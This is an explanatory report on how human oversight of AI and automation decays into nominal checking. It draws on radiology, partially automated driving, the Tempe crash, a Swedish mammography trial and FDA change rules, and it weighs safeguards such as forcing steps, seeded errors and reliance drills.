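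This is one surgeon's recollection, but the general point is right. People can safely forget a skill if another reliable method does the same job when the first one fails, and if they don't need the skill to notice the failure. Pilots may not need to practise with old radio beacons if a second, independent system can navigate for them, but they still need to recognise when an instrument is wrong, or they won't know to switch to that system.

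In surgery, patients still needed someone who could operate the old way until the new methods could handle complications. A hospital can meet this rare need by keeping a few specialists in practice instead of training everyone, as long as one of them can arrive in time.

The hospital could let its radiologists forget how to measure a tumour by hand if a second program can do it, but they need to be able to recognise a tumour as long as the hospital's calculation is based on them catching 30 per cent of B's errors. If B alone made no more mistakes than B with a radiologist, the hospital would need radiologists to recognise tumours only during outages, and a small group of well-practised readers might be enough.

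## Deciding when advice should become automation

The hospital can let radiologists weigh version B's marks as advice, let each mark stand by default unless a radiologist objects, or use the marks alone to decide who gets called back. Use often shifts from advice to default to automation through small changes that nobody treats as a safety decision, even though most hospitals would say they had chosen one of the three options.

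### How advice turns into automation

Suppose the hospital's policy says that a radiologist decides every case. Reading a scan properly takes six minutes, but B is usually right, and after a few months radiologists spend an average of three. The manager sees the queue shrinking and books 20 scans an hour instead of 10. A radiologist who wants to go back to reading carefully no longer has time in the schedule to do so.

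Then customers ask for a button that accepts every "clear" mark on the page, and the vendor adds one. A later release files the scans marked clear overnight, before anyone comes in. B now decides those patients' cases alone, although the policy still assigns that decision to a radiologist. Each step was reasonable given the one before, much like the steps that led programmers to give their coding agents automatic approval.

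An assessor can find much of this drift from advice to automation by asking what happens to a patient if the radiologist does nothing. If B's answer takes effect anyway, it is no longer advice. But radiologists can also stop checking B's answers while the software still requires their approval. If a radiologist clicks "agree" four seconds after opening each scan, B is still an adviser on paper, but her click adds nothing.

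### When a nominal check is worse than none

The middle position can be the worst of the three, because the radiologist is still responsible for the result but has stopped giving it attention. The hospital's formula shows how this can happen with B, which is wrong on 5 per cent of scans.

| How the hospital uses B | Uncaught share | Right answers wrongly overridden | Wrong decisions per 10,000 scans |
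|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists check as they did with A | 30% | 2% | 340 |
| Radiologists check less | 70% | 0.5% | 398 |
| Radiologists approve nearly everything | 95% | 0.5% | 523 |
| No radiologist | 100% | None | 500 |

In the third row, the radiologists catch 25 errors but change about 48 right answers to wrong ones, so their review makes the results slightly worse. People who approve nearly everything may also override fewer right answers. If the radiologists changed only 0.1 per cent of the right answers, the total would be about 485 errors. That is slightly better than B alone, but the improvement would hardly justify a department's salaries.

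Checking reduces the number of errors only if

*AI error rate × (1 − uncaught share) > (1 − AI error rate) × wrong override rate*

With the second row's habits, this holds until B's error rate falls to about 1.6 per cent. If 90 per cent of errors went uncaught, it would hold only until the rate fell to about 4.8 per cent. The less people check, the sooner automation looks better, so a hospital could let checking decline and then cite the decline as a reason to automate. It is fairer to compare automation with the best checking the hospital could realistically sustain, which may be closer to the first row than the third.

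A nominal check has another drawback that the table leaves out. Managers who believe that a radiologist is looking at every scan have little reason to pay for other protections, such as a second program or expert re-reading of a random sample. If they knew that nobody was looking, they might insist on both.

### Eighteen experiments on degrees of automation

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, these could be an alert about a symptom, a diagnosis, a recommended treatment and a pump that gives the drug. They counted automation as greater if it reached a later stage or did more within a stage.

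For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it gets worse with every step. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 when it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. People also tended to lose track of the situation as automation increased (−0.29). The researchers call this overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall.

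The trade-off was steepest in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In those experiments, the averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. For the hospital, this is roughly the step from marking a suspicious area to recommending that the patient be called back. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who still choose the action themselves stay more aware of what is happening.

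The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks, since only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Ranks also show the direction of an effect but not its size, and most of the participants were students. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think are fundamentally different from simple ones. The meta-analysis is also better evidence about outages than about uncaught errors, because a complete breakdown is easier to notice than a wrong mark on a scan, which looks like any other mark.

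People can stay attentive when a computer does part of the work. In a simulated combat flight described in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of the weapon. The pilot therefore still had a decision to make, rather than only a system to watch. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation.

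### Drivers whose job is to watch

Drivers have tested this arrangement on public roads. Partial automation, known as Level 2, steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, studied 10 people who drove with Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) reports that by the end they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS had first reported that disengagement more than doubled, but corrected its figures after finding errors in how it had coded the video. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate. IIHS also noted that neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown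 a safety benefit from adding automatic lane-centring to cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead.

A later study, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), addresses a question similar to the hospital's about updates. It covers 29 people who drove with Pilot Assist while the cars received two software updates. One group drove before either update, one after an improvement to lane-centring, and one after a further change to the attention reminders. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used devices more often with the system on than off. The first two became more distracted during their month of driving, while the third was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout.

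IIHS couldn't say whether the updates caused the differences between the groups. The third group also included only people who drove a lot on highways, so the drivers differed as well as the software. An assessor who compares this year's users of B with last year's users of A can run into the same problem.

The 2024 release also describes 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. At the time, Autopilot measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then escalated to louder warnings and could finally stop the car. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent and escalations fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had learned how soon they needed to nudge the wheel, and they looked away and took both hands off it more often in the seconds around each reminder. Counting only escalations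 would therefore have wrongly suggested that they were paying more attention.

Some people stay attentive when using partial automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), Nordhoff interviewed 103 Tesla users, many of whom took back control because they expected the car to make a mistake. New software releases led some to test the system's limits briefly or to stop using it for a while. The participants were volunteers from online forums, nearly a third of them engineers, and they probably watched their cars more closely than most drivers do. Still, a new version may make some people more watchful at first, which is another reason not to judge it by the first week.

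### Google gives up on the handover

In 2013, Google's self-driving unit, now Waymo, lent partly automated cars to employees with long motorway commutes, on condition that they watched the road. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* reports that Google filmed the employees and warned that it would take the car away if they broke the rules. Employees still texted, put on makeup and used a laptop. Google ended the trial after a few weeks, when one of them fell asleep.

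John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said drivers found it hard to take over because "they have lost contextual awareness", as Gulf Times reported. The company stopped developing features that required a driver to step in in dangerous situations and worked only on cars that needed no driver (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*).

This account comes from the company that ran the trial, which had driverless cars to promote when it published the account four years later. It doesn't include a count of how many employees misbehaved. But people usually behave better when they know they are being filmed, so if employees slept at the wheel while they knew their employer was filming, ordinary customers seem unlikely to do better.

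### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and described what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second, partly to avoid hard stops for false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. Even after that second, the software was not designed to brake if braking could only make a crash less severe.

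The operator was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

Uber's design depended on an operator who was herself relying on the car. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the Volvo system's radar might interfere with the test equipment. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, after a new tablet made the second person's note-taking easier. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Earlier that evening, on the same road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

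The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's drug-impaired crossing and the state's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency also wrote that complacency becomes more likely as automation improves.

That general claim rests on earlier research, and the Tempe crash adds little to it. Uber's software was unfinished and couldn't anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, so near-perfect performance can't have made its operator complacent. The crash is better evidence that someone can stop watching a system known to be flawed, and that an organisation can remove one protection after another while relying on the operator to notice hazards.

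### Which Tesla crashes count as inattention

Tesla sells two partial automation systems. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, while Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can also obey traffic signals and change lanes. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after regulators and others objected to "Full Self-Driving."

In September 2026, nearly three years after Tesla recalled about two million cars to make sure that Autopilot users paid attention, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi called on the US government to act against misuse of both systems. He cited an NBC News report that had found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The videos show that some drivers still sleep, but not how many do or whether the problem grew because the software improved.

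Crashes that happen with the system switched on can have causes other than inattention. The National Transportation Safety Board found inattention and overreliance behind two crashes involving partial automation, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. But the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating a different problem in 3.2 million Teslas, which may fail to warn drivers when fog or glare defeats the system. It is also investigating cases where cars broke traffic laws while driving themselves. An attentive driver might prevent some of the crashes these problems cause, but the software is the initial source of the fault.

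The crash that drew the most attention in 2026 may not belong in either group. On 19 June, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car had been driving itself. The system was on, but NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was going more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street (ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026)). NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released those findings in July. Based on those findings, counting this death as a failure of supervision would exaggerate the danger of relying on the car.

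TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes cars that had stopped on freeways before the impacts. Knowing that Autopilot was on isn't enough to determine why the cars stopped or what the drivers were doing.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been preparing to turn hundreds of thousands of Teslas already on the road into fully automatic cars, according to Condon (2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). The crash record of supervised cars can't show whether this is safe, because drivers prevented some crashes that the cars would have had alone. Suppose supervised cars crash once every million miles and attentive drivers prevent nine crashes out of ten. Without drivers, they would crash ten times every million miles. To estimate the unsupervised rate, Tesla would need to record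 each time a driver stepped in and work out whether the car would have crashed otherwise.

### Cars with nobody to take over

Waymo offers the best evidence for removing the driver altogether. By its own count, its driverless cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

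Independent researchers reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The advantage ranged from 35 per cent in San Francisco to 76 per cent in Phoenix, except in Austin, where the cars did slightly worse than people, though on a small sample (Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026)).

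These figures are evidence against a general rule that a person must always be in charge. Such a rule would have kept a bored driver in each Waymo, which would have added little safety at best and might have kept the cars off the road. But the figures compare Waymos with people driving ordinary cars, so they don't show that a car designed to hand over control would be safer with nobody to take over.

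Waymo's freeway service shows the limits of an average. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Three of them had entered a construction closure on the same road on the same day, and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It had paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made changes, and resumed the rides from late July. It has since paused them again nationwide, while its rides on city streets have continued. Freeways had been open to its cars in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

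None of this overturns the 82 per cent figure, but that figure wasn't evidence about construction zones on freeways. Three cars in one closure also suggest that automated errors differ from human ones, because a fault in shared software can repeat in every car that meets the same cones, while drivers make their mistakes separately. Waymo had made changes after the incidents in May, so the correction needed as much testing as the original system.

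Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by older versions. He also said that remote staff still help the cars when they run into trouble. Waymo has removed the human driver, who would have had seconds to react, and kept people for problems that can wait.

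### Reducing the human role on purpose

Some medical organisations have decided how much human work to remove and measured the results. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women's mammograms to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI, in which software sorted the scans by risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

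Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but this could be chance, so it isn't yet certain that the extra cancers found at screening would soon have caused trouble.

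Uber and the Swedish researchers both removed a second human observer. In Tempe, the remaining operator had to notice rare failures in a moving car, and nobody was measuring whether she did. In Sweden, a radiologist still read each mammogram, a second one stayed where the risk was highest, and a randomized comparison would have revealed worse results. The trial supports replacing one of two readers with this kind of AI. It didn't test removing both readers or letting the remaining one gradually start approving everything.

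Utah has gone further with a less dangerous task. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample.

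In the pilot, the AI's output is advice for the first 100 patients and automation after that. This skips the default stage, in which a physician could object but usually wouldn't. Everyone involved also knows when the change happens, unlike in the hospital where the vendor added a button.

Meeting the thresholds is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If reviewers find no harmful prescription among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. That is 3 in every 100 patients after a clean record of 100, and 6 in every 1,000 after a clean record of 500. This assurance may be enough for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using if it irritates the skin, but it would be far too weak for a drug that can kill. Both limits also hold only if the physicians recognise every harmful prescription, including one for a patient whose rash isn't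 acne.

### Automate, keep checking or hold back

An organisation that wants to avoid the inattentive middle has three options. Legal duties may rule one out, but otherwise the choice depends on how well the AI performs alone and what people add.

| Choice | When it fits | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Automate | The AI alone does less harm than the AI with people who really check | Results for the AI alone on each kind of case it would decide, and a tested way for it to stop safely or refer a case it can't handle |
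| Keep real checking | People prevent more harm than they add | The uncaught share and wrong override rate at normal workload, after habits have settled, and enough time on the rota to check |
| Hold back | Neither condition holds, or nobody has the evidence | None beyond the failure to meet the other two |

The time a person has to intervene matters as much as the system's error rate. A person who must step in within two seconds is a poor safeguard for a system that rarely fails, as Google concluded. If the AI can stop the car or put the case in a queue, a person can take minutes to look at the problem afresh. A designer who can't provide a safe stop has strong reason not to automate, and to doubt that supervision will make up for the lack of one.

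What the hospital should do with B depends on which row of the earlier table turns out to be true. If the uncaught share settles at 70 per cent, the hospital should install B and protect the time for checking. If the radiologists approve nearly everything B suggests, automating would cut wrong decisions from 523 to 500. But radiologists with version A make only 480, so the hospital should keep version A unless it can restore the checking.

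The hospital doesn't have to make the same choice for every scan. Suppose B marks 6,000 of the 10,000 scans as clear with high confidence and misses disease in 12 of them. With the habits in the second row, radiologists who checked those scans would catch about four of the missed cases and needlessly recall about 30 healthy patients. Automating this group would reduce the number of errors, but the hospital should do it only if it considers one missed case less bad than about eight needless recalls. At three minutes a scan, automating would also free 300 hours for reading the other 4,000 scans, where nearly all of B's errors are. If the radiologists used that time to catch four more equally severe errors there, they would make up for the four missed cases, and the 30 healthy patients would still avoid a recall.

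## Choosing safeguards that keep people checking

If the hospital installs version B and leaves the decisions to its radiologists, it needs a way to stop them accepting 70 per cent of B's errors. Suppose a safeguard lowers that share to 50 per cent, so that 250 errors a year reach patients instead of 350. If the safeguard adds a minute to each of the 10,000 scans, it takes about 167 hours of radiologists' time a year, or 100 minutes for every extra error they catch.

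People who look harder for mistakes also see some that aren't there, and this can cancel the gain.

| | Wrong override rate | Uncaught errors | Right answers changed to wrong | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.5% | 350 | 48 | 398 |
| Safeguard | 0.5% | 250 | 48 | 298 |
| Safeguard | 1% | 250 | 95 | 345 |
| Safeguard | 2% (as with version A) | 250 | 190 | 440 |

The safeguard lowers the total only if the wrong override rate stays below about 1.55 per cent. The hospital might still want it at 2 per cent, because it would have 100 fewer uncaught errors and about 142 more wrong overrides, and a missed cancer is usually worse than a needless recall. But a trial that counts only the errors people catch doesn't measure the wrong override rate, so the hospital can't use it to work out which row applies.

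### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts the quick acceptance of an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on AI advice. In an online experiment, they asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave wrong suggestions for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

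When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time with the plain display and 48 per cent with a forcing step. They found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time with the plain display and 27 per cent with the forcing step, compared with 49 per cent for people with no AI. The forcing step therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost with the plain display.

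Across all the meals, forcing made no real difference to accuracy (57 per cent against 56). These averages imply that it made people about five percentage points less accurate where the AI was right. That loss is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, it matters more as an AI improves. With an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time, the loss roughly cancels the gain where the AI is wrong. If the same two effects held with version B, which is wrong on 5 per cent of scans, forcing would leave radiologists nearly four points less accurate.

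The three forcing steps worked about equally well, which is a reason to doubt that the slowest one is worth the extra time. Requiring radiologists to record their own reading first would add 500 hours a year if it took them from three minutes a scan back to six. A 30-second wait would add 83 hours, though a busy radiologist could answer email during it. She could also get around the recording step by typing "clear" for every scan to make B's mark appear.

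Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps did not reduce the AI's biasing effect, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had seen a hint of this. People got better at spotting the ingredient whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking, but only those who enjoyed it clearly improved on the whole task, and they liked the forcing steps less than the plain display. By contrast, *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection combined with explanations reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

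### Showing how unsure the AI is

If people can see which answers are doubtful, they can check only those. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw how unsure the model was about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. Everyone could follow the answer's links or search the web before deciding.

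None of the displays made people more accurate or changed how long they took. Shading the doubtful words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 per cent, and agreement rose for wrong answers as well as right ones.

Scores for each reasoning step changed checking the most. People clicked links on 32 per cent of questions instead of 56, and searched the web on 25 per cent instead of 34. The scores may have mainly removed needless searches rather than made people complacent, because people who saw them searched on 34 per cent of the questions the AI got wrong and 16 per cent of those it got right. Searching didn't differ reliably between the two among people who weren't shown uncertainty. The more selective searching didn't lead to more right answers, perhaps because the questions were hard even for people who looked things up.

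The displays can't be more reliable than the scores they show. Villavicencio and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o mini, and kept its overconfident scores because users would see them in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues also say that language models can't reliably express uncertainty. A scan-reading aid that gives one probability per scan is easier to test. About nine in ten of the old scans that B rated 90 per cent likely to show disease should have shown it. If only seven in ten did, the hospital should correct the scores before anyone sees them.

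### Explaining the answer

An explanation can make an AI's wrong answer more convincing, even though it is meant to help people spot faulty reasoning. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong, while highlighting made no notable difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical review, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and that people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to check.

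Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Checking also took less effort than working alone for the law students who reviewed default judgments, because each recommendation linked to the page it depended on.

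For the hospital, explanations may therefore help with false alarms but hardly at all with missed cancers. When B outlines a suspicious patch, a radiologist can judge it in seconds, but when B marks a scan clear, it has nothing to outline, so the radiologist has to read the whole scan to check it.

General warnings are even easier to add, but they are less effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a study in which telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail worked better, helping people detect errors in three kinds of task. An on-screen warning that "B often misses tumours near metal implants" would be more useful than one that says "B can make mistakes".

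### Pay and feedback

Holstein and colleagues give a simple condition for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer instead of working the problem out:

*AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − effort ÷ stakes*

The stakes are what she gains from a right answer plus what she loses from a wrong one. Raising them shrinks the last term, which gives her more reason to do her own work. Suppose a radiologist is right on 94 per cent of scans. With version A, which is right on 90 per cent, she would read the scans herself if she valued the effort saved at less than 4 per cent of the stakes. With version B, which is right on 95 per cent, no bonus would be large enough to make her do so, unless she could tell which scans she reads better than B does. The condition ignores the option of combining both judgements, but it shows why money alone may not be enough.

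Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested pay and feedback together. They gave people reasoning puzzles that had tempting wrong answers, let them consult a chatbot, and controlled whether the chatbot was right. They call uncritical acceptance of its answers "cognitive surrender".

In their third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and got immediate feedback on every answer. When these people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for people who got neither the rewards nor the feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2 per cent against 87.6 per cent). The hospital would want both effects, since they mean fewer uncaught errors and fewer wrong overrides.

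Even so, the paid group accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent when people solved a puzzle without the chatbot, so they were probably trying harder at everything. People also need time to make that effort. In another of the experiments, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy with the chatbot available from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent.

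Shaw and Nave didn't test pay and feedback separately, but other experiments suggest that feedback accounted for much of the effect. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film-trivia experiment, pay without feedback helped players only a little. Jones and colleagues gave people feedback without pay, which more than halved the share persuaded by an AI that was always wrong. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison. Radiologists may wait months for a biopsy or a follow-up scan to show whether they were right, so the hospital can't easily give them the immediate feedback used in these experiments.

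### Planting errors in daily work

Seeded errors avoid this delay because the hospital already knows the correct answer. The software can alert a radiologist within seconds of her accepting a false mark. Regular seeding also makes wrong outputs more frequent, which should make people less likely to overlook them.

Yin and colleagues propose paying a bonus for each seeded error that a person corrects. Suppose a complete check costs a radiologist $1 in effort, a check that catches half the errors costs 25 cents, and the hospital wants her to catch half. If one output in 20 contains a seeded error, a $20 bonus is enough by their formula. The hospital would pay an average of about 50 cents per scan, however accurate the AI was. Paying her for every correct scan instead would cost about $19.50 per scan if the AI was wrong 5 per cent of the time, and $99.50 if it was wrong 1 per cent of the time.

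Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations. Their model also assumes that effort only removes errors, so reviewers never override the AI when it is right. In practice, a radiologist offered a $20 prize for finding mistakes might start to see them where there are none, so the hospital would have to penalise false alarms as well. And if she can recognise the seeded errors, she can collect the bonus without checking anything else, so Yin and colleagues suggest seeding real mistakes the AI made in the past.

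A cheaper version uses feedback instead of payment. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare it to the fake scam emails companies send their own staff. In their example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important planted medical error. The system blocks these emails. A doctor who tries to send one gets a warning at first, and a training course if it keeps happening.

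If one scan in a thousand were a drill, the hospital would run ten drills a year, or one for each of ten radiologists. That is too few to keep them alert or to reveal much about any of them. At one in a hundred, each radiologist would get about ten a year. Failing a drill doesn't prove that a radiologist relies too much on B, because she might have missed the same tumour without it. To tell the difference, the hospital would need her results on similar scans read without the AI.

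Hunter and colleagues warn that the drills may make staff anxious or too sceptical of good advice, or lead them to switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They add that doctors may need the power to suspend drills in an emergency, and that drills in nuclear command would be too dangerous outside a training environment. They propose a trial with at least 150 medical students but report no results of their own.

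### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

The hospital can also focus checking on the scans where B is most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, B was confident that 6,000 scans were clear and missed disease in 12 of them, so the other 4,000 scans contained 488 of its 500 errors. If the hospital used the one-minute safeguard only on those 4,000, and it worked as well there, radiologists would catch about 98 extra errors in 67 hours, compared with 100 in 167 hours if they used it on every scan. B would also be wrong on about 12 per cent of the scans they checked closely, so they would see its errors more often.

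*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) takes this further by training the AI for the team's results instead of its own accuracy. This AI may do worse when it is unsure in exchange for doing better when it is confident. Suppose radiologists accept every confident mark and catch half the errors among the doubtful ones. With an aid that makes 200 confident errors and 300 doubtful ones, they miss 350 errors. With an aid that makes 50 confident errors and 550 doubtful ones, they miss only 325, although the aid makes 100 more errors in total.

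This works only if the AI's confidence is reliable. A new scanner could produce a kind of image B has never seen, and B could misread it with high confidence while nobody checks. The same paper warns that people must stay alert to such failures even when a confident model has a good record. The hospital should send a random sample of the confident scans for a full reading too.

### Using a deliberately weaker AI

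Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters is weak evidence for some people's more radical proposal to give people a less accurate AI on purpose. The recruiters paid more attention to a mediocre AI than to a good one, but the difference in their own accuracy could easily have been chance.

In the scan-reading example, version A is the weaker AI and leads to 480 wrong decisions, compared with 398 for B. A hospital that cares much more about missed cancers than needless recalls could still prefer A, because it lets 50 fewer errors through. A better option is to install B and seed errors in another 500 scans, so that radiologists see as many wrong marks as they did with A. If they became as alert as they were with A, they would miss 150 of B's real errors and wrongly override about 180 right answers, making 330 wrong decisions. The seeded errors don't add to this total because the software withdraws them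 before they can hurt anyone.

This is also the main ethical objection to the weaker AI. Some patients would get a wrong result from an error that the hospital had chosen to put there, and they would not have agreed to be harmed to keep their doctors alert. Sparing more patients than it harms would justify the policy only if the weaker AI were the least harmful way of keeping people alert, and it probably isn't, since the hospital could use seeded errors instead. Keeping A for a few more months while the hospital tests B is different, because the hospital isn't adding errors to a working system.

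Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes an experiment in which people judged paintings, sarcasm and other things with advice from an AI that was usually better than they were. When the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence, people's accuracy rose by 2 to 6 per cent, depending on the task. The AI made no more mistakes than before. People did better because they had been ignoring good advice and now followed it more often, so the result does not support using weaker AI. In a hospital where radiologists already accept 70 per cent of the AI's errors, exaggerated confidence would probably make matters worse, and it would make the confidence scores unreliable for picking out doubtful scans.

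### Which safeguards have evidence from real work

Concentrating human attention has the best evidence, because the Swedish mammography trial tested it in ordinary screening. The evidence for feedback is one encouraging but uncontrolled case, the winter when Snellman's region ranked its forecasters every week. A randomised trial tested links to sources using real court files, but the people checking were law students in a single session.

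Neither of the two proposals for seeded errors includes a trial on people. According to Yin and colleagues, data-labelling systems often check workers on tasks with known answers and use the results to decide bonuses. But nobody makes the AI fail on those tasks, so a worker with a good AI can pass nearly all of them by accepting its answers. The evidence for forcing steps, finely detailed uncertainty displays and pay combined with feedback comes mostly from short experiments, many of them online. Participants took about 15 minutes in Buçinca and colleagues' study and about 24 in Villavicencio and colleagues', too little time to get used to a safeguard and work around it, as drivers did with Tesla's attention reminders.

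The hospital should therefore start with close checking of the 4,000 doubtful scans and, on non-urgent scans, add seeded errors with immediate feedback. It should track both wrong overrides and uncaught errors from the first day. If the share of errors that go uncaught is still near 70 per cent after a few months, the 67 hours would do more good if used for six-minute second readings of the 670 scans where B's confidence is lowest.

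## Deciding what should trigger a new review

The figures behind the hospital's approval of version B can change after installation. The vendor may release another update, a manager may start sending B harder scans, or the radiologists may gradually stop checking its marks. The hospital should choose its review triggers before B goes live, when nobody has bad results to explain away. Most existing rules require a review when the software changes, so a change in how people use it may not trigger one.

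### US rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, the manufacturer must file a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or greatly alters its intended use. The effect can be positive or negative, so a vendor that retrains a scan-reading aid to significantly improve patients' outcomes will probably need a new 510(k).

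The 2017 guidance also covers gradual improvements. Manufacturers compare each new version with the one in their most recent 510(k), rather than with the previous release, and file again once the changes add up to a significant effect. Otherwise, a vendor could halve an aid's error rate over ten releases, none of which seemed important on its own.

But the guidance covers only software changes. If radiologists stop checking the output of an aid whose code hasn't changed, the manufacturer has nothing to file. FDA does tell manufacturers to consider an update's unintended consequences, and a drop in checking could reasonably count as one, but FDA's example is an operating-system upgrade that disrupts other parts of the software.

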